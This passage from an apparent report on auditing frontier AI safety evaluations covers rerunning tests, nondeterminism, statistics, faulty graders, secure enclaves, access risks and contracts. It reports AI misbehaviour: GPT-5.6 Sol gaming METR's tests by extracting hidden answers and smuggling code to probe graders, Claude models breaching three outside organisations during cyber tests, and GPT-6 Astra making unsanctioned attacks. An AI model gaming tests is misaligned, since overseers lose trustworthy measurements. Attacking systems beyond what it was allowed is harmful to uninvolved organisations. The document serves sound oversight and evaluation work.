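The monitoring data give some reason to think this is practical. Across all 189 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues detected an average of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, and they detected none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. But most changes involved open models on hosting companies' servers. The study did not monitor consumer apps, which may get new prompts, tools and routing rules much more often.

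Brundage and colleagues accept that automation will not remove all the costs of auditing, and that these costs rise with the level of assurance. Cost is a convincing objection to repeating a full audit after every update, but a much weaker one to expiry rules, because an auditor that cannot afford a new test can still mark the old finding as expired.

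## Reproducing a safety test result

An auditor who has the right checkpoint and configuration may still get a different score from the developer's. "Reproducing" a result can mean regrading the developer's transcripts, rerunning the developer's test, or testing the same safety claim in another way, and the meaning of a different score depends on which of these the auditor did.

### Rescoring, rerunning and testing another way

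In rescoring, the auditor regrades the transcripts from the developer's 100 hazardous cyber tasks. The model isn't run again, so any change in the score must come from the grading. If the developer counted 20 solved tasks and the auditor does too, the developer graded those transcripts correctly, but the auditor still doesn't know what the model would do on a second attempt. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a scorer can give quite different runs the same mark, so similar scores may show only that the scorer is stable.

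In a rerun, the auditor uses the developer's tasks, harness and grader to produce new transcripts. A similar score suggests that the original score was not a fluke and that the developer's records are good enough for an outsider to follow. It doesn't show that the test was sound, because a grader that wrongly rejects correct answers will reject them again. A different score can come from chance, a difference in the set-up, or a mistake on either side. The auditor can rule out a difference in grading by scoring both sets of transcripts with the same grader.

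An auditor can also test the claim with its own tasks, or have specialists try to use the model for an attack. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be free to define their own metrics instead of only validating the ones a company picked. Agreement between different methods is stronger evidence than a successful rerun, but disagreement is harder to interpret because the methods may measure different skills. If the model breaks into a realistic company network, there is reason to doubt it is safe to release, but the developer's reported score of 20 may still be correct.

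### The records a rerun needs

| What to record | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Identifiers of the model and its configuration | To run the system that the developer ran |
| Every prompt, exactly as the model received it | Software may insert text that is missing from the saved template |
| Tools, their versions and their permissions | A task may be impossible without a particular tool |
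| Sampling settings, including the temperature and random seed | They control how the model chooses among possible tokens |
| Token and time limits | A model that runs out of either fails tasks it might have finished |
| Number of attempts, and how they count | The best of ten attempts is not comparable with a single one |
| Version of the grader and its marking guide | A small change in the rules can move the score |
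| Excluded tasks and runs, with reasons | Exclusions change what the score is a fraction of |
| The score for each task in each run | Totals hide which tasks the two sides disagree about |
| Full transcripts, including those of crashed runs | To rescore the runs and look for cheating or faults |

The temperature sets how randomly the model picks its tokens, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the effect of this and other settings on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for a model to fix. DeepSWE-preview, an open coding model, solved 31.4% of them at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero, with the same harness. Another model, Devstral-2, solved 63.5% with one harness and 34.9% with another. A difference in one setting could therefore explain why a model solves 30 tasks in an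 auditor's test but 20 in the developer's.

The number of attempts has a similarly large effect. In a different harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once, but only 15.5% all five times. If a model solved a task in *c* of *m* runs, the chance that *k* of those runs, picked at random, include at least one success is

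1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. For a task solved in two of ten runs, the chance with five attempts is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. This measure suits many dangerous capabilities, since an attacker can often try again. For a claim about how reliably a product serves its users, the 15.5% may be more relevant.

Reproducing a test result requires matching the whole prompt, including details that people rarely consider part of the test. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of the same models on different chips. One model's template inserted the current date into the system prompt. When a series of tests ran past midnight, the change of date produced differences of up to 37.6% between chips where there would otherwise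 have been none.

Evaluators don't always run the same tasks, even on well-known tests. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, the research institute Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the test's 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its computers. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, while Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models. Epoch expects its exclusions to have a negligible effect on the overall score, but the hypothetical developer is only five tasks below its threshold, so each exclusion needs a reason that the auditor can check.

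### Why the same input can give different outputs

A perfect record of a test doesn't guarantee the same answers when the test is rerun. Small rounding differences can change which token is most likely, even at a temperature of zero.

A computer rounds after each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ from *a* + (*b* + *c*) in the last digit. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most models, split long sums into parts. The order in which they add the parts depends on the type of chip and the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model assigned "know" a 49.75% probability of being the next word and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same input, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model chose "have" and the rest of the sentence changed.

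An auditor who uses a shared service can't control the batch size, because it depends on how many other people are sending requests. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, considers variation in batch size the main reason services give inconsistent answers (quoted in Willison, 2025). In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the company reports that it sent one prompt 1,000 times to a model on standard serving software and got 80 different answers. After it rewrote the calculations so that the batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were identical.

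Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on scores. They ran small open models at zero temperature on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On a set of 30 competition maths problems from 2024, where each problem is worth more than three percentage points, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 points across the combinations. On a set of 500 problems, its standard deviation was about one point. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones reduced the standard deviation to zero on the small set and 0.12 points on the large one. The length of the model's answers to the competition problems also varied, with a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens, so a tight token limit could cut the model off in one run and not in another.

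Different words often lead to the same final answer, so comparing text is a much stricter test than comparing scores. Cooper and colleagues ran models on three types of GPU and found that between 31% and 100% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark, produced different text on at least one pair of GPU types. On a single type of GPU, up to 25% of comparisons differed. After they fixed the order of additions in the largest part of the calculation, only one problem across three models and four benchmarks still produced different text. These models had at most 8 billion parameters, and each ran on one chip. A frontier model spread over many chips may be harder to control. For open models, some serving software already offers a deterministic mode, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. Customers of a closed service get less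 help. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI lets them set a random seed and returns a "system fingerprint" that helps them notice changes, but it warns that identical requests may still produce slightly different outputs.

A system may also look deterministic by accident. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small Qwen model on inputs of different lengths. With 384 tokens, a batch size of 8 or 16 slightly changed the gap between the scores of the two leading tokens in about 54% of steps. A batch size of 32 never changed it, and with 512 tokens no batch size did. An auditor who checked only the longer inputs would have missed this effect. Input length and batch size therefore belong in the record, if the developer can supply them.

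Small differences matter more when a model works as an agent, because each step depends on the results of the last. Bjarnason and colleagues ran every set-up ten times, and the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Runs still diverged with the temperature set to zero. In one pair, a model wrote the same 93 tokens and then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. It then searched a single file in the first run and a whole directory in the second, and only the wider search led to a correct repair. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, reports a larger swing on a single task, where a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

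Rounding does not explain every discrepancy. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found similar levels of rounding variation in different models, and concluded that gaps between their benchmark scores more likely come from the models' own probabilities or the length of their answers. For most purposes, an auditor does not need identical outputs. Exact replay can help show that a transcript is genuine, but it may reproduce an unusually poor run, so the auditor needs to see how much the model's results vary to find out what it can do.

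### Comparing 20 solved tasks with 30

Suppose the auditor reruns the developer's test and the model solves 30 of the 100 tasks. If the auditor knows only the developer's total, it can treat the two results as independent samples. With *p*₁ = 0.2, *p*₂ = 0.3 and *n* = 100 tasks on each side, the test statistic is

*z* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*] = 0.10 / 0.0608 ≈ 1.64.

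A result is significant at the 5% level if *z* is at least 1.96, so this one is inconclusive. If the true success rates were equal, a gap this large would appear in about one comparison in ten. The auditor also can't report that the two scores agree, because the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −2 to +22 percentage points, a range that includes both no difference and a very large one.

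A larger test would help. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between 20% and 30%, each side needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)² = 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01 ≈ 290 tasks.

Writing another 190 hazardous tasks would be expensive. The auditor can get more from the existing 100 if the developer shares its score for each one, because both sides ran the same tasks. Suppose the records look like this:

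| | Developer solved | Developer failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Auditor solved** | 18 | 12 |
| **Auditor failed** | 2 | 68 |

On 86 tasks the two sides got the same result, so these tasks give no sign of which side did better. If there were no real difference, each of the other 14 would be equally likely to favour either side, like a coin toss. The exact test, a version of McNemar's test, calculates how often 14 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 2:

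*p* = 2 × [C(14, 0) + C(14, 1) + C(14, 2)] / 2¹⁴ = 2 × (1 + 14 + 91) / 16,384 ≈ 0.013.

That is good evidence of a real difference, from the same 200 results. The strength of the evidence depends on how much the solved tasks overlap, which the totals don't show. If 25 tasks had succeeded only for the auditor and 15 only for the developer, the totals would still be 30 and 20, but *p* would be about 0.15.

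The small *p*-value doesn't show what caused the difference. It can also be misleading if the developer chose which run to publish. If the developer's three runs had scored 20, 24 and 27 and it published the 20, the difference from the auditor's run would look more significant than it was. The coin-toss model is also wrong if tasks fail together, for instance because the server went down for an hour.

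Several runs on each side guard against both problems. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many are necessary, and the usual formula gives their figures:

runs per side = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*²,

where *σ* is the standard deviation between runs and *δ* is the gap to detect. Their median *σ* was 1.5 percentage points, so detecting a gap of two points takes 9 runs on each side and a gap of one point takes 36. A test with 100 tasks instead of 500 would be noisier. If the tasks were otherwise similar, *σ* would be about 3.4 points, and the auditor would need two runs per side to detect a gap of ten points but eight to detect one of five. Five points is the distance between the developer's score and its threshold, so a single run could not reliably show which side of the threshold the model is on.

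Repeated runs show how the model performs on these 100 tasks, which is enough to check the developer's claim. To estimate how well the model would do on other similar tasks, the auditor needs to add new tasks rather than repeat the same ones.

The developer and the auditor should agree before the rerun to use the same tasks and share the score for each task. They should also agree on the number of runs, the statistical test and how large a gap between their results counts as a disagreement. An auditor who makes these choices after seeing the results can unintentionally pick the analysis that gives the more interesting answer.

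### How graders and faulty tasks change a result

In June 2026, the choice of grading rule changed one published result more than 20-fold. METR (2026) was measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. On another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the tests it had to pass.

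| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of its three estimates a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors. It also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so two teams using the same grading rule might still get different results. By publishing all three estimates, METR let readers see how much the result depended on the grading rule.

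The same problem could arise in the invented rerun. Suppose that in five of the 12 tasks that succeeded only for the auditor, the model found the hidden text in a badly protected file and never broke into the target. If the auditor counts these as failures, its score falls from 30 to 25. That leaves nine disputed tasks instead of 14, split 7 to 2, and *p* rises to 0.18, so the difference from the developer's result is no longer significant. The score of 25 still reaches the threshold. Counting all five as successes is also defensible, because real attackers use badly protected files too. The marking guide should specify how to count such cases before anyone runs the test.

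If an auditor reruns a developer's test using the same faulty task, the rerun won't reveal the fault. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, although experts had screened the whole set before its release. The most common fault was a test that rejected correct solutions. One test required a function named "get_annotation", but the task description didn't include that name. Other tests checked for features that the description left out.

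OpenAI's 59.4% figure comes from tasks that a strong model had trouble solving, where faults are most likely, so it does not apply to the rest of the set. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. Epoch AI estimated the share of invalid tasks at only 5% to 10%, and noted that this depends on how strictly the reviewer judges.

Tests that reject correct answers make a model look less capable, which in a safety test favours release. If 16 of the hypothetical developer's 100 tasks were impossible, the model would have solved 20 of the remaining 84, or 24%. The threshold of 25 tasks would be 30% of the solvable tasks, which may be less cautious than the company intended.

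Faults can also raise a score. After the first audit, OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the set's 731 public tasks were broken. Some had tests so lax that an incomplete repair could pass. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, but only roughly 70% of the tasks were sound, so the models must have passed some of the broken ones. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, marked 200 tasks as broken. Human engineers marked 249, and were more than twice as likely to find a test too lax. An auditor who uses AI agents to check a large task set should expect them to miss some faults, and have people review a sample.

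### Logging tools and reporting standards

Most of the record can come from the software that runs the test. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing framework, saves a log of each run with the settings, every message and tool call, and the score for each task. A user can rescore a saved log with a different scorer without rerunning the model. If the developer and the auditor both use Inspect, the auditor can start rescoring on the day it receives the files. Testing software records only what passes through it, so the log will not include the server's batch size or a hidden change to the model behind the API unless the developer adds them.

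STREAM, a voluntary standard published in 2025, sets out what developers' model reports should include about tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under the standard, a report explains what threat the test is meant to measure, how the tasks were built and graded, how the model's capabilities were elicited, and how its performance compares with that of humans. This lets an expert judge whether the test was reasonable, but to rerun the test, an auditor also needs the tasks, the harness and the transcripts, which a developer would rarely want to publish.

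Such standards are far from universal. Evaluators told NPR that nothing determines what their reports include or leave out, and Conrad Stosz of Transluce called transparency "quite poor overall right now". Several evaluation organisations have adopted AEF-1, another voluntary standard, under which they answer questions about the conditions of their work and any conflicts of interest. A reader could learn from the answers that the evaluator had too little time, but they would not help a second team repeat the measurement.

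### Sharing tasks while keeping them secret

A rerun requires the developer to share its tasks, and a task becomes much less useful once it leaks. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a public test, it had GPT-5 question three other models about the tasks over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one task's description and solution from the task's identifier alone. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training.

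For public tasks, OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings. A canary string is a unique piece of text placed in every file of a test so that developers can find those files in their training data and remove them. It works only if the developer searches for it, and the search misses copies from which somebody has removed the string. OpenAI also recommends tasks that experts write privately. However, outsiders could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro only by reading the tasks. They can't tell whether a private test's graders reject correct answers unless the company lets them see the test.

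If the test tasks are secret, an auditor has to use its own and can't compare results task by task. Each set would then need about 290 tasks to detect a gap that 100 shared tasks could reveal, even if both sets were equally difficult.

The auditor's own tasks are at risk too, because any task it sends through the API reaches the developer's servers. Unless the developer agrees not to keep the task or train on it, the auditor should not count on it as an unseen task in future tests. The auditor can also publish a hash of its task set before the test to prove that it did not change the tasks after seeing the results.

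A reasonable compromise is for the auditor to read and run all 100 of the developer's tasks under supervision, add a smaller set of its own that the developer has never seen, and publish a few retired tasks so that readers can judge their quality. The new tasks also help detect leaks. If the model solves 30% of the old tasks but only 10% of new ones that specialists consider equally hard, it may have been trained on the old ones. With 30 new tasks, 10% is only three solved, so the auditor would need a larger set before drawing that conclusion.

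## Secure environments for testing and for confidential material

When an auditor tests a developer's model with its own tasks, each side has confidential material that the other could misuse: the developer's weights and training methods, and the auditor's unseen tasks. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the usual trade-off, in which either the evaluator gives the developer its prompts or the developer gives the evaluator its weights.

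In practice, the evaluator usually risks exposing its benchmark. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights in readable form to keep a benchmark secret. Evaluators instead send their prompts through an API, and the prompts may accidentally end up in training data even if the developer promises not to keep them. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models.

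Developers also have reason to worry about the security of outside access. In April 2026, Anthropic was investigating a report that an unauthorised group had gained access to its restricted Mythos model through an outside vendor's systems (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*).

### RUSI's seven risks

A taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, has mapped the developer's side of the problem. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three online workshops and on consultations with individual experts. The 39 people involved included evaluators and staff of frontier developers, and Google supported the project. The seven risks are:

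- **Model theft:** somebody obtains a working copy of the model, either by copying the weights or by training another model on a large number of its answers.
- **Capability reconstruction:** somebody learns enough about the training methods to build a similar model.
- **Model manipulation:** somebody changes the model itself, for example by adding a hidden backdoor.
- **Jailbreak or safety bypass:** somebody gets past the safeguards without changing the model.
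- **Accidental exposure:** sensitive information gets out through a human or technical error.
- **Credential compromise:** an attacker steals an evaluator's login.
- **Access persistence:** an account keeps working after the evaluation has ended, and somebody exploits it.

Hurel and colleagues say these risks could lead to weaponisation, such as using a model to automate cyberattacks. Their example of accidental exposure is LLaMA, which Meta distributed to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full version, including the weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

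The taskforce's matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. A high rating means the access is a primary means of attack, without which the attack would be significantly harder. A medium rating means it meaningfully helps an attacker, and a low rating means its contribution is indirect or limited. Read access to a model's internals rates high for theft, because someone who can read the weights may be able to copy them. Query-only access rates medium for theft but high for safety bypass. Permission to change the internals rates high for manipulation, and Hurel and colleagues consider it the riskiest kind of access overall.

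The ratings are based on academic research, publicly reported incidents and the experts' views, and are described as indicative. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and a rating does not estimate how often an attack would happen or how much an auditor would add to the existing danger. Querying, for example, is rated high for safety bypass, but trying to bypass the safeguards is often the auditor's job, and ordinary customers can already try it. The rating is therefore a poor reason to refuse an auditor access to a public model, though a better one to be careful with a helpful-only version, which has few safeguards left to bypass.

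The matrix's seven categories also leave out the case where a developer learns the auditor's tests, although evaluators took part in the workshops.

Most of the controls that Hurel and colleagues propose are familiar from computer security. Evaluators log in with hardware keys and get only the access their task requires, the developer records and reviews their sessions, and accounts expire automatically. Managing logins and removing old accounts matter for every kind of evaluation, because a stolen or forgotten account makes the other risks worse.

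### Six working arrangements

These controls reduce the risk to the developer but do little to hide the auditor's tests. How well an arrangement protects each side depends largely on who controls the computer used for the work.

| Arrangement | Who has to trust whom | What the auditor can do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote interface | The auditor trusts the developer with its prompts and to serve the agreed model | Whatever the interface offers, from queries to running code alongside the model | Building and running the interface |
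| Company-issued laptop | The auditor trusts the developer not to watch its work; the developer trusts the auditor not to copy from the screen | Read records and use internal tools from a distance | The auditor may be unable to use its own software |
| On-site room | Much the same, but the developer can also control what people carry in and out | Examine material that may not leave the building | Travel and short working visits |
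| Clean team | Both sides, and the auditor's own colleagues, trust a few named people | Compare secrets from both sides | Team members may have to stay off related work |
| Secure enclave | Both sides trust the chipmaker and the enclave's software | Run code that both sides have approved | Joint approval of the code, and some loss of speed |
| Cryptographic proof | The auditor trusts the mathematics, but still needs evidence that the developer used the right weights | Confirm that particular weights produced a particular answer | Far more computation than running the model |

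Auditors usually test commercial models through a remote interface, which is enough for most black-box work. It suits tasks that the auditor can safely reveal.

A laptop issued by the developer can give an auditor roughly an employee's view of the developer's records. The developer can block copying, log what the auditor opens and disable the laptop if somebody steals it. But the developer can also see from the log what the auditor is looking for. If the auditor searches for every job that used the hazardous task set, the developer's staff may guess that the auditor suspects an unreported run. The developer could reduce this problem by letting only its security staff see the log, and only after an alarm.

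A room on the developer's premises protects material better against copying, though auditors can still remember what they read. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine its records on its premises in the summer of 2026. This arrangement is less suitable for long tests, which may run overnight or need the auditor's own computers.

Competitors planning a merger often need to compare confidential data before they are allowed to share it, so they commonly use a clean team, a small group that sees both sides' data and passes on only agreed conclusions. In an audit, two members of the auditor's staff might read the developer's training methods and tell their colleagues only whether the methods support the safety claim. The developer could also form a clean team, whose members load the auditor's tasks and take no part in training models. Clean teams cost little to set up, but everyone else has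 to rely on their members' discretion and judgement.

A cryptographic proof lets an auditor verify that a model's answer came from particular weights without seeing those weights. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of sealed fingerprint of the weights. It then runs the model on the auditor's prompt and produces a proof that those weights gave that answer. The developer still sees the prompt because it runs the computation. The proof also doesn't show whether the test was good or whether customers get the same weights. Because producing the proof takes heavy computation, the method is least practical for the largest models and for tests in which a model works for hours.

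### How a secure enclave hides both the model and the tests

Only the enclave is designed to keep both the weights from the auditor and the prompts from the developer. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a key that exists only while the enclave is running, so the owner of the computer cannot read the memory from outside. Before sending anything confidential, each side checks that the chip's signed hash of the software matches the version it agreed to.

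The software needs as much scrutiny as the chip. If the enclave allowed remote logins, an administrator could change the program after the chip had signed the hash. The enclave's operating system therefore disables remote login, keyboard and screen, and its programs can send out only what both sides have approved. Trask and colleagues write that a cloud company hosting the enclave would have to collude with the chipmaker to break these protections.

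Both sides may also want to hide parts of their code, because a developer's code for running its model can reveal the model's design, and an auditor's code can reveal how the auditor marks answers. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, provided the enclave restricts those parts to an approved list of basic operations, such as adding arrays of numbers, that cannot send data out. Each side then knows that the other's hidden code cannot leak its secrets, even without knowing exactly what that code does.

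### The pilot with Anthropic and the UK institute

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried the procedure with staff from Anthropic and what is now the UK AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe how it worked:

1. Anthropic and the institute each set up a server. Anthropic's held a model and the institute's held a set of biology questions. Each server also held an invented mock version of its contents in the same format.
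2. The team prepared an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, with an Nvidia H100 graphics chip, and connected it to the two servers. This required changes to firewall rules and explicit approval from both sides.
3. A researcher used the mock versions to write and try out the evaluation code, then submitted it with rules on how the enclave could use the real files and who would receive the result.
4. Both organisations reviewed the code and the rules. They could also check the enclave's software through verification services run by Microsoft and Nvidia.
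5. Each organisation approved and signed the code without seeing the other's confidential files.
6. The servers sent the real files to the enclave over an encrypted connection, and the enclave ran the evaluation.
7. The researcher received the result, and the enclave shut down and removed what was left.

Creating and approving the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

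The pilot covered only small, non-production systems. GPT-2, which OpenAI published in 2019, stood in for Anthropic's own models, and the questions were five rows from a public dataset. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot did not achieve the central aim of having two organisations protect assets that were actually confidential.

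### A test on a commercial Gemini model

In 2026 OpenMined and Google ran another trial, using Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models. AVERI tested it in an enclave on Google's cloud, with prompts from a reserve set that no model had processed. The prompts came from MLCommons, a benchmarking organisation, and covered hazards such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI's staff decrypted and marked the answers themselves. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own secret prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

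This was a much more realistic test than the 2024 pilot because both the weights and the prompts were confidential. But AVERI had to trust Google more than the design intends. Google owned the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. Outsiders could not rebuild some of that software from its source code to check the hash. Google's engineers also could not run Gemini using only published code, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or restrict the hidden parts to approved operations. Google told AVERI about this problem, and AVERI accepted it.

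An auditor therefore could not have ruled out that the hidden code mishandled the auditor's prompts. If a third company had hosted the enclave, an auditor would have had to trust Google less, but the hidden code would still have been a problem. Even so, the test made an accidental leak into training data much less likely than an ordinary API would have. The paper gives no scores, so it provides evidence about the method but not about Gemini's safety.

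Secrecy also prevented Google from checking AVERI's work. Google could not see the prompts or the answers, so it could not have discovered a faulty question or a harmless answer that AVERI's staff had marked as dangerous. An auditor could let the developer inspect a few used tasks afterwards, or ask a second auditor to check the marking.

More such tests may follow. The US standards agency, NIST, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers' and data owners' material, and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

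### How much an enclave slows a model down

*Double Blind Evals* puts the slowdown from confidential computing at less than 5%, but this figure comes from Nvidia, which makes the chips. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the slowdown on a machine with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. They work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from a low figure, but they ran each workload with and without the protection on the same machine.

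| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Large open model on four chips, well configured | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight chips, well configured | About 3% |
| Training on eight chips | 10% to 13% |
| Unsuitable settings or workloads | 30% to 40% |

The model in the first two rows had 229 billion parameters, so the protection is practical for models far larger than GPT-2. Almost all of the slowdown came from encrypting communication, since the calculations ran as fast as before. Each command from the main processor to the graphics chip took about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. In an artificial test with 181 commands per step of text generation, a step took 2.4 times as long. When the program bundled the commands into one, the step took 4% longer.

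Running in an enclave would probably slow fine-tuning about as much as it slows other training. An auditor who copies activations out of the graphics chip at every step could lose more speed than one who only sends prompts, because the enclave encrypts each transfer and the copying may prevent the program from bundling its commands.

Asad and Grunseid used a single machine, but the largest frontier models need many. They also assumed the enclave was secure. Earlier enclaves had weaknesses that let attackers infer secrets, for instance from the time an operation took. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that communication between many chips would create new opportunities for such attacks. A developer might reasonably allow a small commercial model into an enclave but refuse to put its most capable one there.

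### Keeping the tests away from real systems

The arrangements described so far protect the developer and the auditor from each other, but tests of hacking ability can also harm people unconnected to either. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three outside organisations from a partner's test environment or while interacting with it.

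According to figures quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents in six of them. Four of those six runs affected the same organisation. The earliest incident was in April, about three months before the review. Valverde (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, reports that a configuration error had left internet access available. Anthropic attributed the error to a misunderstanding with its testing partner and said the models had not deliberately tried to escape.

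According to a timeline from the security company Rescana, Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day after finding suspicious transcripts. Anthropic confirmed the three incidents on 24 July and notified the partner and the affected organisations on 27 July. It was still trying to reach one of them when it published its account on 30 July.

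These events suggest precautions that a developer and an auditor need to arrange before a hazardous test. The test network should have no internet connection unless a task requires one, and then only to listed addresses. Before each series of runs, somebody should confirm that an attempt to reach an outside address from the test environment fails. The agreement should name the person responsible for this check, because each side can easily assume that the other has done it. Isolation can make a test less realistic and easier for the model to recognise as a test, so the auditor may need to build imitation websites and services inside the closed network.

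Both sides also need a written list of the systems the model may attack. According to Rescana, the Claude models wrongly treated every system they could reach as part of the exercise. A clear instruction might have helped, but would not be a sufficient safeguard. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations. The network should therefore block access to every system not on the list.

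Somebody has to monitor the tests while they run. Checking a sample afterward would probably have missed the six runs that Anthropic found, which were about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read a random 1% of the transcripts would have had a 6% chance of seeing any of the six, and one who read 10% would have had a 47% chance. An automatic alarm for any attempt to connect to an unlisted address would cover every run at little cost. It would also work in an enclave, where the developer cannot see the auditor's prompts.

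*Double Blind Evals* speculates that an enclave could also help with containment, because if a model tried to alter its harness or surroundings, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop. But the hash in the Gemini test described the software as it was loaded, so it might not reveal a change made later in the computer's memory. The hash check also wouldn't stop a model that left the software alone and attacked an outside system over a connection left open by mistake.

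When an alarm sounds, the person on duty needs the authority to stop the run without asking a manager on either side. Stopping should cut the network connection, end every copy of the model and cancel its passwords, while preserving the logs. Anthropic stopped its evaluations before it had confirmed the incidents. This was sensible because stopping for a false alarm delays testing by only a few days, while a real attack may continue during the time it takes to confirm it. A halt can leave a dangerous ability untested, so the developer should not count the missing evaluation as a pass or use the interruption to justify releasing the model without that evaluation.

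Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers and evaluators agree in advance how to notify each other of breaches. An agreement for hazardous tests should also require them to notify any outside organisation the model reaches, with a deadline that starts when somebody first suspects a breach. The organisation affected in April was warned in late July at the earliest, so before then it had no warning that would prompt it to investigate what had happened on its own systems or change the passwords involved.

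## Contract terms: scope, time, publication and payment

An auditor with good technical access may still fail to produce a reliable public finding, because the contract determines which questions it may ask and which answers it may publish. In the earlier example, the developer ran its hazardous cyber tasks three times, scored 20, 24 and 27, and published only the 20. Even if no one lied, several ordinary contract terms could keep the 27 out of the auditor's report.

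### How weak terms bias a finding

| Term | Weak version | Effect on the published finding |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The developer lists the claims and records that the auditor may examine | The auditor confirms the 20 but has no right to look for other runs |
| Time | Access ends after a week | The auditor repeats the test but cannot fine-tune the model, so it may underestimate what the model can do |
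| Interviews | The developer picks the staff and sits in | Nobody mentions the other runs |
| Publication | The developer can redact or veto the report | The auditor knows about the 27, but readers do not |
| Payment | The developer pays and decides whether to renew | The auditor has a reason to play down the 27 as a fluke |
| Disputes | The developer decides what the contract means and can end the work | The auditor gives up its request for a list of runs rather than lose all access |

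An audit can be sound even if its scope is narrow. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, covered seven agreed questions, and METR listed what it had left out. But if a developer picks only claims it already knows to be true, the auditor will accurately confirm each one, and readers will think better of the company than a broader audit would justify. A contract can reduce this bias by letting the auditor choose at least one question after seeing the records.

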